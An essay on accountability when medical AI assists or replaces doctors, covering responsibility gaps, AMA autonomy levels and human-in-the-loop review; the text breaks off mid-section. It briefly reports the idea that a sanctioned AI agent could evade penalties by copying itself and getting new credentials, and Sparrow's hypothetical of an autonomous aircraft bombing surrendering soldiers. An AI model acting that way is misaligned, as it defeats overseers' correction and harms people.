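# Accountability and the case for AI that assists rather than replaces human judgement in health care and other high-risk fields

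## What accountability, assistance and replacement mean in medicine

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does parts of health-care work which once needed a trained person, such as reading a scan, drafting a clinical note or scheduling surgery. Much of it is already routine in the United States. Angus, Khera and colleagues reported in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the October 2025 report from the medical journal *JAMA*'s summit on AI, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools and that 90% of US health systems had adopted some form of AI in medical imaging. Many of these tools give a finding to a doctor, who decides what to do with it. A few reach a conclusion or start a treatment without a doctor. Whether software should have that power depends partly on how accurate it is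 and partly on who answers to the patient when it is wrong.

Accountability means having to explain a decision, accept sanctions for it and put right any harm it causes. Liability, the legal part of accountability, means having to pay or face a penalty when harm occurs.

### The four parts of accountability

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, a body entitled to question the agent. The forum can demand information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's model is clause 61 of Magna Carta (1215). It allowed any four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a complaint to the king, and allowed the twenty-five to enforce redress by arms if he gave none. The sanction matters most in this account because it gives a powerful agent a reason to answer the forum's questions.

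In medicine, "accountability" covers four things that can occur separately: explaining a decision, being open to blame for it, being open to sanction, and compensating the person harmed.

A person can owe an explanation for a harm without being at fault. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an apology and an account of what happened, but someone who opens a door and breaks an unseen vase behind it owes neither. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, whose analysis Giubilini uses, argues that this is because the driver already had a duty to guard against hitting people, whereas nobody has a duty to guard against breaking unseen vases. Doctors have a professional duty to prevent harm to patients, so a doctor who misses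 an early skin cancer must explain the miss, whether or not she was careless.

Someone who has to answer for their conduct remains open to blame only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a justification, which shows that the conduct was not faulty, from an excuse, which admits the fault but gives a reason not to blame the person for it. For example, a doctor who followed a sound guideline has a justification, while one who prescribed the wrong dose because the laboratory sent another patient's result has an excuse.

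A doctor can also be sanctioned, or a patient compensated, without anyone being blamed for an injury. A licensing board can discipline a doctor for poor records when no patient came to harm, and a no-fault fund can pay an injured patient without proof of an error. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a European viewpoint from 2026, treats such funds as one possible model for medical AI, but warns that on their own they may do too little to deter carelessness. Where no fund exists, fault still affects whether victims are compensated. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that findings of fault serve partly to compensate victims, typically through civil litigation. A responsibility gap, meaning a harm from a machine for which nobody can fairly be blamed, may therefore leave the patient without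 compensation as well as without an explanation.

### How doctors answer for their decisions

A doctor's explanation starts with the medical record. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents 71 US licensing boards, and a commentary on JD Supra notes that its guidance does not bind them. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) applies long-standing duties to the new tools. A doctor should be ready to explain why they followed an AI recommendation, and should write down the reason if they depart from it. Following the software without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, the level of practice that the profession expects, even if the patient does well. When a system is too complex for anyone to trace its steps, FSMB still expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it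 reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard. Poor records were the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions by state boards from 2015 to 2019.

Doctors are accountable for their professional judgement, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) says they violate their duties if they apply no human judgement to an AI output. Licensing boards can sanction doctors, up to taking away their right to practise. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* records 3,938 new cases in the year, of which 535 chiefly alleged substandard prescribing and 1,545 other substandard care. An opened case is only an allegation, but boards regularly discipline doctors. At a single meeting in March 2026, the Texas Medical Board (2026) disciplined 19 doctors, and nine of the orders concerned the standard of care.

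A patient seeking compensation can sue for malpractice, and must ordinarily show that the doctor's care fell below the standard and caused the injury. Courts judge the standard largely by what other doctors do. Under the Bolam test, which Giubilini quotes, they consider whether the doctor followed a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". A prescribing error can lead to a hard conversation with the patient, a board inquiry and a lawsuit, or only to the conversation.

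### What could apply to software, its maker or a hospital

Few of these mechanisms apply to software. A program can log its inputs and outputs, which provides part of an explanation, but the log may contain nothing a patient would recognise as a reason. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot explain her own diagnosis to a patient because an opaque system produced it.

Blame and sanction raise a deeper difficulty. Giubilini observes that nobody can morally blame, professionally sanction or legally punish a tool. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls this problem "sanction incapacity" and argues that because an AI agent cannot experience or internalise a consequence, a process aimed at the agent itself remains incomplete. Engineers can retrain a faulty system or switch it off, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats such corrective feedback as a form of sanction. It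 also notes that a sanctioned agent could evade the penalty by copying itself and acquiring new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm might close it and open another.

Compensation is the easiest part of accountability to separate from a person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes that AI agents should have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they cause. An injured patient could then collect compensation without anyone deciding whether software can be guilty, although a person or company would still have to pay for the capital or insurance.

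Makers and hospitals are better candidates for accountability. A maker can explain how it trained and tested a product, and a hospital can explain why it bought the product and how it monitored the results. Both can pay damages, and regulators can threaten penalties such as withdrawing a maker's permission to sell or a hospital's permission to operate. Blame is harder to place inside a large organisation, where a decision passes through so many people that no individual may have had enough knowledge or control to deserve it. Licensing boards can't solve this problem because, according to the FSMB, they regulate the doctors who use a tool rather than the tool itself.

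Hospitals have not settled how to divide these duties either. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, separates legal liability, the clinician's duty to review AI outputs, the hospital's duties of procurement and monitoring, and the vendor's duties of accuracy and transparency, and judges all four under-specified. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it was unclear who was accountable for 12 missed cases. Responsibility is usually assigned to the clinician. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from the same year, found 13 papers that did so, and two that observed how much influence over decisions had moved to vendors, developers and the designers of clinical workflow.

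### Grades between augmentation and replacement

Augmentation is the use of AI to inform a human who makes the decision, while replacement is the use of AI to make and carry out a decision that a human used to make. The American Medical Association (AMA) provides a detailed scale between the two in its billing codes, which US hospitals and insurers use to identify services for payment. Its *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, based on what the software produces and the role its output plays in care. One code carried such a label in 2021, and the CPT Editorial Panel has since accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The panel revised the definitions in May 2026, effective January 2027.

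Assistive software detects clinically relevant data without drawing a conclusion, so a doctor must interpret the result and report on it. A National Law Review summary gives the example of an algorithm that assesses the risk of poor heart function from an electrocardiogram. Augmentative software derives a new kind of measure from its input. One such tool estimates fractional flow reserve, which shows how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow, without an invasive procedure. The distinction has been hard to apply. The AMA has listed an imaging tool that sorts burns into healing and non-healing as assistive, but this seems to conflict with the revised text, which reserves derived categories for the augmentative class.

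Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinically meaningful conclusion with no doctor involved at the time. The example is retinal imaging, in which software examines pictures of the back of the eye for disease, such as the damage that diabetes can cause. The appendix divides this class into three levels:

- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a doctor must implement or reject it.
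- At Level II the software's action goes ahead unless a doctor stops it, and the doctor must have a reasonable opportunity to do so, for instance through an alert.
- At Level III the software starts treatment by itself and continues until a doctor intervenes, while doctors review its performance, typically over many treatments.

The billing term is therefore broader than the usual meaning of autonomous AI, which is AI whose individual decisions take effect without a human's approval. Retinal imaging software, which is Level I, replaces a specialist's reading of the image, but a doctor still decides what to do for the patient. AI that is autonomous in the usual sense begins at Level II.

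Engineers and lawmakers describe the same boundary by whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors decisions and can step in. Level I puts the doctor in the loop, and Levels II and III put the doctor on it. If a busy doctor does nothing, the treatment waits under Level I but goes ahead under Levels II and III. The billing class does not settle which arrangement a hospital must use. The National Law Review cautions that the law may require human oversight of software classed as autonomous under the billing codes.

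### What makes a use high-risk

The FSMB ties a tool's risk to its function, reasoning that the danger to patients generally grows as the tool's work comes closer to the practice of medicine. That is a fair first approximation. A more precise test would consider how severe the harm from an error is, whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely someone is to notice the error in time.

A missed skin cancer can kill. Treatment may come too late, and nobody has a reason to look again after a reassuring result. A false alarm causes distress and perhaps needless treatment, but follow-up tests will often expose it. A designer may therefore accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, as in a lung-cancer system that Giubilini discusses. These considerations also interact. Even a grave error matters less if a pharmacist will catch it the same afternoon, and the importance of a slight error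 grows if it recurs unnoticed in thousands of patients.

Administrative work can be unsafe by this test. Angus and colleagues give the example of software that schedules operating rooms. It could change how soon patients get urgent surgery, and the hospital might never trace the change to the software, because no rule requires anyone to evaluate such tools.

### The example of a prescription renewal

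Suppose a patient asks to renew a prescription for an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure medicine, and an AI system handles the request. ACE inhibitors can raise the level of potassium in the blood, especially when the kidneys work poorly, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. A blood test in the patient's record shows that their kidney function has worsened since the last prescription, so the old dose may now be too high. But if the renewal is refused, the patient's blood pressure could climb. A careful doctor would probably check the potassium and reconsider the dose before signing.

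In the first version, a doctor is in the loop. The system drafts the renewal, and the doctor sees it before it goes to the pharmacy. She can approve it or override it, which means rejecting or changing the AI's recommendation. If she approves the old dose and the patient comes to harm, her name is on the record, the patient can ask her for reasons, the board can examine her judgement, and a court can award damages. This is true even if she clicked past the kidney result without studying it.

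In the second version, the system sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy without anyone's approval. A doctor may look through a list of renewals at the end of the week, which puts her on the loop, or no doctor may look at all. If the system failed to account for the kidney result, the patient stays on the old dose, and their potassium may rise for weeks without symptoms, which could be fatal. A blood test would reveal the danger in time to correct it, but a routine renewal gives nobody a reason to order one. Afterwards the patient or family can turn to a doctor who never saw the request, the hospital that switched the system on, or the company that built it.

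Some people would keep a human decision-maker because they think every patient should have someone who judged the case and can answer for it. Others would let AI act alone where it does better, arguing that requiring human review can lead to deaths and that companies can answer for any harm the AI does. Advocates of staged deployment would start with low-risk uses and allow riskier ones as evidence accumulates, so the system would handle appointments long before it handled this prescription.

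## The case for keeping a human decision-maker

Some doctors would want a person to approve the blood-pressure renewal even if software made fewer mistakes than they do. They argue that high-risk decisions need someone who can answer for them, that AI cannot do so, and that a human must therefore decide. That conclusion does not yet follow, because the software's maker or the hospital might answer in its place. A complete version of the argument needs four premises:

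1. Nobody should make a high-risk decision, or leave it to a machine, unless someone can answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for a decision.
3. When an AI system decides alone, no person or organisation can fairly answer for the decision in its place.
4. A human who makes the decision can answer for it.

If all four are true, a human should make high-risk decisions.

The claim that someone must answer for a decision is a moral one, and no study of AI's accuracy could settle it. Whether a human decision-maker can answer for it is mostly a question of fact, since it depends on her having enough time, information and authority to judge the case. The other two premises mix fact and morality. Software cannot lose a licence, and makers often cannot predict what a trained system will do with a particular patient. These facts support the premises only if we also accept the moral judgements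 that answering for a decision requires being open to punishment and that blame is fair only where there was control.

### Why a learning machine may leave nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they must know the relevant facts and have a choice about what to do. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by supplying a manual that explains what the machine will do. An operator who then switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

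A machine that learns upsets this division, because nobody can write a manual that predicts its behaviour. The programmer of conventional software writes every instruction and can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Its programmer cannot tell from the weights what it has learned, and can only test how it responds. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error in use, so they change after the maker's last tests, and making errors is part of how they improve. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted the delay and nobody in the building chose it, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

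Matthias's medical example is a system that looks for lung-cancer cells in images of biopsy samples. Its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if users knew the system's limits, because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error. A human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias rejects this remedy in a footnote because the system was meant for places that have no such expert. He accepts that there is a responsibility gap without holding that a human must decide. He concludes that society will not give up learning machines, so it must find a way to address the gap in both morality and law.

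Matthias's reasoning is strongest for software that keeps learning in use. If the maker instead fixes the weights before sale, it can measure how often the software errs and on which patients, and we can blame it for selling a product it knew was too unreliable. Matthias rightly replies that a statistic cannot rule out a particular error, but doctors also act on statistics. A surgeon may know how often an operation causes serious bleeding without knowing which patients will bleed, and she is still accountable for choosing to operate.

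Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the responsibility gap to argue for a prohibition on autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Its software correctly detects the surrender, but the aircraft bombs them anyway for a reason, perhaps the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime.

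The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong target, in which case the army took on the risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

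The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate for responsibility, because she knew the risk. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for the shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for a choice she did not control.

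Sparrow also considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. The army could destroy the aircraft, but he sees no sign that it would suffer. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to bear full responsibility for killing.

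Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Armies would also have less reason to obey the laws of war if nobody could be prosecuted for breaking them. Both points apply to medicine to some degree, since bereaved families want reasons and the threat of sanctions encourages care. But patients, unlike enemy soldiers, can agree to the risks. Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and he condemns a weapon only if it typically leaves nobody responsible. Blameless deaths are common in medicine, because even correct treatment can fail. To use Sparrow's argument against medical AI, one would have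 to show that the AI typically leaves nobody responsible for the harm.

John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, observes in a 2016 paper that people who see a serious harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it, and that they will keep looking when a robot caused the harm. If neither the robot nor its makers deserve punishment, no one is a proper target for it. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and one danger he sees is that people will find a scapegoat. This may be a reason to keep a person in charge who could deserve the blame. Someone who distrusts the wish to punish could equally take it as a reason to rely less on punishment and more on compensation.

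### How doctors make the case

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made a medical version of the argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. In extracts published in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is getting better at diagnosis and can already match or exceed doctors on written cases and electronic records, so their argument does not depend on AI making mistakes. They reserve management for doctors, meaning the choice of tests, treatments and follow-up that suit a particular patient.

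NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, written by a doctor who studies these choices, describes two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, whose biopsies show the same slow-growing prostate tumour. Each could have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and changes in sexual function. The usual alternative is to monitor the tumour. A correct diagnosis does not show which man would rather live with the tumour than with the side effects.

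Parsons and Rodman argue that real patients often differ from those in clinical trials because they have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or different goals. Good care therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation". They also argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. They add that the doctor owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome.

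The claim about motive is the more distinctive part of the argument, and researchers could test it. The motive may not always favour the patient, because fear of blame can also lead doctors to order needless tests to protect themselves. Software has no such motive. The patient has the best claim to choose between a tumour and the side effects of treating it. The doctor's role is to help the patient choose and to answer for the advice.

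The AMA similarly holds that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, and it adopted policies to this effect at its annual meeting in June 2026. The policies go into most detail about health insurers, which use AI when deciding whether to pay for treatment. The AMA opposes replacing a doctor's review of these decisions with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal. It also wants audits of the tools after significant changes to a model, its training data or the guidelines, and a full review every year.

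A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan needs reasons and someone to appeal to. Disclosure and audits could supply much of this without a doctor deciding every claim, so the AMA's demand for a doctor's review needs a further argument. The policy also fits poorly with the AMA's own billing codes, which already provide for software that starts treatment by itself.

The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published in August with the Digital Medicine Society, is more open to giving work to machines. It lists five lasting responsibilities of doctors: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology and advancing the profession. The AMA says it does not aim to preserve every task doctors now perform, and it wants doctors to help decide which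 responsibilities technology can safely support. It says patients will need accountability from doctors because technology alone cannot provide it, but gives no argument for this. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* notes that the framework came out in the same week as an essay in *JAMA* predicting that AI alone would give better care than doctors.

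The framework also ties accountability to training, since doctors can oversee AI only if they keep their own expertise. Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) apply this concern to medical education in *Tool or Teammate?*. They discuss how to protect practice without AI, and argue that accountability, rather than AI's capability, should determine how it is introduced into training.

The American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members in internal medicine and related fields (ACP, 2026), held in its 2024 policy that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions (quoted in Medical Economics). It gave a reason for this position in an ethics paper released on 31 August 2026, arguing that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance (Psychiatric Times, *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice*, 2026).

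According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the College would allow autonomous AI only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and only if someone could always bring in a clinician. This fits a case for human decision-makers that applies only to high-risk decisions. The College also treats deskilling, the loss of a human skill through reliance on a machine, as an ethical problem, because an automated system's errors harm patients if doctors can no longer catch them.

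Doctors stand to lose work and status if AI decides alone, so their associations' support for keeping a human decision-maker is weak evidence that the argument for it is sound.

### Arguments from empathy, trust and error rates

Medical bodies often present accountability, empathy, trust and safety together as reasons to keep a human decision-maker. Any one of these reasons could fail even if the others held.

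An argument from empathy applies to decisions made face to face, such as how to tell someone that a cancer has spread. It barely applies to a radiologist who never meets the patient, although the accountability argument applies to her fully. If patients came to find software as comforting as a doctor, only the empathy argument would weaken. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* makes this distinction even within therapy. It keeps some tasks under human leadership "not because they are more relational but because they are responsibility bearing". These include judging whether a client's decline is passing distress or something worse, and deciding when to change the treatment plan.

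Patients' trust depends on their beliefs, which may change as they get used to the technology. Epocrates reports that the College's paper cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. Trust is also different from accountability, because a patient can trust a system that nobody answers for or distrust a doctor who would answer for everything. Hirmiz's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, treats compassion and trust as parts of the relationship between patient and clinician. It treats responsibility gaps as a separate, systemic problem, along with biased and mistaken decisions, and rejects replacing clinicians on both grounds.

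The argument that humans should decide because AI currently makes too many errors fails once those errors become rare enough. *Beyond the Exam* makes an accountability argument that does not depend on AI's performance. It proposes "ethical redlines", decisions that should stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. Anyone who would keep a human decision-maker regardless of error rates must accept that some patients will die whom better software would have saved. Someone who would drop the requirement once AI made half as many fatal errors should acknowledge that their argument rests at least partly on the error rate.

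### Is there really a gap?

Several philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what it does. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that blaming a person for what they controlled is only one way of holding someone responsible. People can also demand an explanation, insist on changes and correct or restrict the system. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

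*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects more directly that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent picture of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the machine only does what people built and installed it to do, those people are responsible, but if it really decides for itself, it is an agent and should bear responsibility. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is an answer to this, because children make decisions for which we do not hold them fully responsible. But a child has her own fears and wishes, and renewal software probably has nothing comparable. The less the software resembles an agent, the more natural it is to look for fault among the people behind it.

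In the renewal case, investigators would have many possible failures to check. The maker may never have tested the software on patients with failing kidneys. The hospital may have failed to connect it to the laboratory results, or ignored complaints in the first month. These are ordinary human failures, and a careful investigation would often find one. A true gap in accountability remains only where everyone took reasonable care and the software still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

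Harm without fault also happens with doctors, but defenders of human decision-making can reply that a blameless doctor still knows the patient, can explain what she was thinking and can apologise for her own decision. After a blameless software error, the people involved may have nothing to explain except how they tested the product. Where there was fault, the evidence may be in company files that patients cannot see. These are real disadvantages, but they amount to a shortage of good explanations, which is a weaker claim than that nobody is responsible. Makers and hospitals could reduce that shortage with better records and investigations.

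### Could a company or a hospital answer instead?

When an airliner crashes, the airline must explain what went wrong and compensate the families, even if the pilot did nothing wrong. A drug maker is accountable for a dangerous side effect even though nobody at the company chose the patient's treatment. The makers of AI and the hospitals that use it could be accountable in a similar way. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of the ethics of AI in radiology and oncology, found strong agreement that responsibility belongs with people and institutions, who should share it according to their roles. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command provides a way to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons.

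According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias now thinks that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". He seems to be worried about power, since a company that could answer for its products may still be powerful enough to avoid doing so.

Philosophers have long asked whether an organisation can be morally answerable as well as legally liable. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgement about the options and has the control to choose between them. A hospital seems to meet these conditions when it decides whether to let software renew prescriptions. Its committees can weigh the evidence, and it can limit the software or switch it off.

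By Sparrow's standard, however, a hospital could not be responsible for anything, because it cannot suffer. We could then blame only the individuals in it, and sometimes none of them would deserve much blame. But people do blame companies themselves, for instance when a drug maker hides evidence of harm. If this practice makes sense, responsibility cannot require the capacity to suffer, and Sparrow needs another reason for excluding machines. He could point out that present AI systems have no stake in their decisions, whereas a company consists of people who can lose money, jobs and reputations, and who can change its conduct to avoid the loss.

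The analogies with airlines and drug makers show that an organisation can be accountable alongside an individual, since a pilot usually flies the aircraft and a doctor usually prescribes the drug. They do not prove that an organisation can be accountable alone. An implanted defibrillator is a closer comparison because it detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval. We expect its maker and the clinic that programmed it to answer for faults. But its task is much narrower than managing a patient's medicines.

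An organisation may also explain an error in terms of the system as a whole, when the patient wants to know why it happened to her. Patients interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted a clearly identifiable person to be responsible, and one said that there "has to be a physician behind it". A hospital could meet part of this demand by appointing a doctor to investigate each serious error and speak to the family.

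The claim that no organisation can fairly answer for an AI system's decision therefore looks too strong. Organisations can explain, pay and accept sanctions, and there is a reasonable case that they can deserve blame. How far the law makes them do so is a separate matter. But they may have no one who considered the individual patient before the decision took effect.

### Must the person who answers also decide?

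A rule that an identifiable person must answer for each decision does not require that person to make it. A senior doctor answers for the work of trainees without approving every step. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person could agree in advance to answer for what a machine does, even with no other causal link to its actions. In return, the person would enjoy the prestige of a high office.

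A hospital could apply the idea to prescription renewals. Its medical director would publicly accept responsibility for every renewal the software issued. She could decide which patients the software handled, order audits and suspend it at any time. If a patient came to harm, the family could question her and the licensing board could discipline her. This arrangement would meet the demand that someone be accountable, even though the AI issued renewals without human approval.

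One reply is Matthias's principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they do not control. The director's agreement does not fully remove this injustice, especially if she had to sign to keep her job. She might become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system they had little control over. Still, a director who can restrict the software and switch it off has considerable control over how often it harms patients. Her agreement makes it fair to ask her for explanations and perhaps for her resignation, but it is less clear that she would deserve blame for an error she could not have foreseen.

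Parsons and Rodman would object that the director had not reasoned about the patient. A doctor who considers one patient's kidney result before signing may notice something that a director responsible for thousands of renewals never sees. But the director has a strong reason to care about the overall error rate, which matters more to most patients than how carefully a doctor reads any single request. Evidence is needed to determine which arrangement harms fewer people.

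The same standard of control applies to a doctor who approves each decision. Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, but expected the speed of combat to push humans out. He also saw that the problem can return even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as an enemy relies on the software's judgement, and if that judgement is wrong, it is hard to say that the pilot is responsible.

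Doctors in the prostate-cancer study accepted that they remain responsible, but pointed out that they do not control how AI systems are designed or work. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* would allocate accountability according to control and role, so clinicians would not answer for the internal failures of models they did not develop, deploy, control or audit. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* keeps clinicians accountable for how they interpret and apply an output, but gives health services more of the responsibility for validation, training and oversight once a service officially adopts a system.

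The accountability argument therefore supports keeping a human decision-maker only where she has enough control for the decision to be her own. A doctor who discusses Tomás's treatment with him and knows why he fears the side effects has that control. But a doctor who approves hundreds of renewals in an afternoon, spending a few seconds on each, may have less control over what happens to patients than the medical director who can switch the software off.

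## The case for letting AI act alone where it does better

A doctor who signs hundreds of prescription renewals in an afternoon may also do harm by changing a dose that the software got right. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks such harm will outweigh the benefit of review as AI improves. He made this argument with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay from August 2026. They expect AI alone to give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI.

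The essay's claim covers five cognitive tasks: getting medically relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. According to the essay, generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed doctors at all five, and the gap will widen because the models are improving quickly while doctors' reliance on AI may erode their skills. Surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy still need human hands, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes in its account of the essay. The essay forecasts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", and a September op-ed by Emanuel and Baker-Butler has a similarly limited title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

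### How a reviewer can make good software worse

A reviewer can catch the software's errors, but she can also introduce errors by overriding correct recommendations. As the software improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more chances to introduce them. Emanuel made this point to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

Suppose software with that accuracy handles 100,000 prescription renewals and gets 100 of them wrong. A doctor who reviews them all catches half of the errors but wrongly changes one in every 1,000 correct renewals. She removes 50 errors and adds about 100, so patients receive about 150 wrong prescriptions instead of 100. If the software had got 10,000 renewals wrong, the same doctor would have removed 5,000 errors and added only 90. In general, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that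 the reviewer catches, and *s* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*).

By the same arithmetic, software could be more accurate than a doctor and her review could still improve the results, if she chose well when to step in. How serious the errors are also matters. A doctor who stopped five fatal doses and made twenty harmless changes would have helped her patients. So the authors need evidence for their rule that AI alone does better than a human-AI team once the AI is consistently better than humans alone. They rely largely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine, and on experts' tendency to distrust advice from algorithms. They apply the rule to people "in (or on) the loop".

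### Can the wish for someone to blame justify extra deaths?

Suppose the authors are right about some task, and 15 in every 100,000 patients die when a doctor must review the software's decisions, compared with 10 when the software acts alone. A rule requiring review would cause five more deaths per 100,000 patients. Before treatment, none of the patients knows who will die, and on average each is safer without the reviewer. It is hard to see how a hospital could justify the rule to them by saying that their families could hold a doctor responsible if they died.

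Accountability may well make doctors careful, as defenders of review may argue, but the figure of 15 deaths already includes that benefit because the doctor knew she would have to answer for her decisions. The remaining benefits come after the harm, when the family receives an explanation, an apology and perhaps the knowledge that someone has been penalised. These matter to bereaved families, but most would surely give them up for a better chance that their relative survived, and a hospital or company could provide some of them anyway. Danaher's observation that people look for a culprit after a serious harm helps explain why they want a reviewer, but it doesn't show that meeting this wish justifies five deaths.

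One reply is that some of the ten patients who die under the software would not have been among the original fifteen. A doctor might have caught the error that killed one of them, and his family could complain that the hospital removed the check that would have saved him. But most safety measures harm some people who would otherwise have been safe. Seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars, and we still require them because they save many more. Still, the complaint gives the hospital a strong reason to explain its choice to the family and compensate them.

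A more serious difficulty is that the argument from avoidable deaths depends on an agreed measure of which care is better. Deaths provide one for prescription renewals, but they do not settle a choice like Tomás's between treating his tumour and monitoring it. The argument therefore gives Parsons and Rodman, whose views UVA Research News reported, little reason to change their minds. It is also only a case against compulsory review. A hospital could let software act alone by default and still offer a doctor to any patient who preferred one and accepted the extra risk.

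### The comparison with driverless cars

Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare a doctor who uses AI to a person driving a car with automatic safety features. They made the comparison in a reply to Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who published it on his Substack (Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*). By their figures, cars with human drivers and these features kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. If that is right, replacing the drivers would prevent about four in ten of the deaths.

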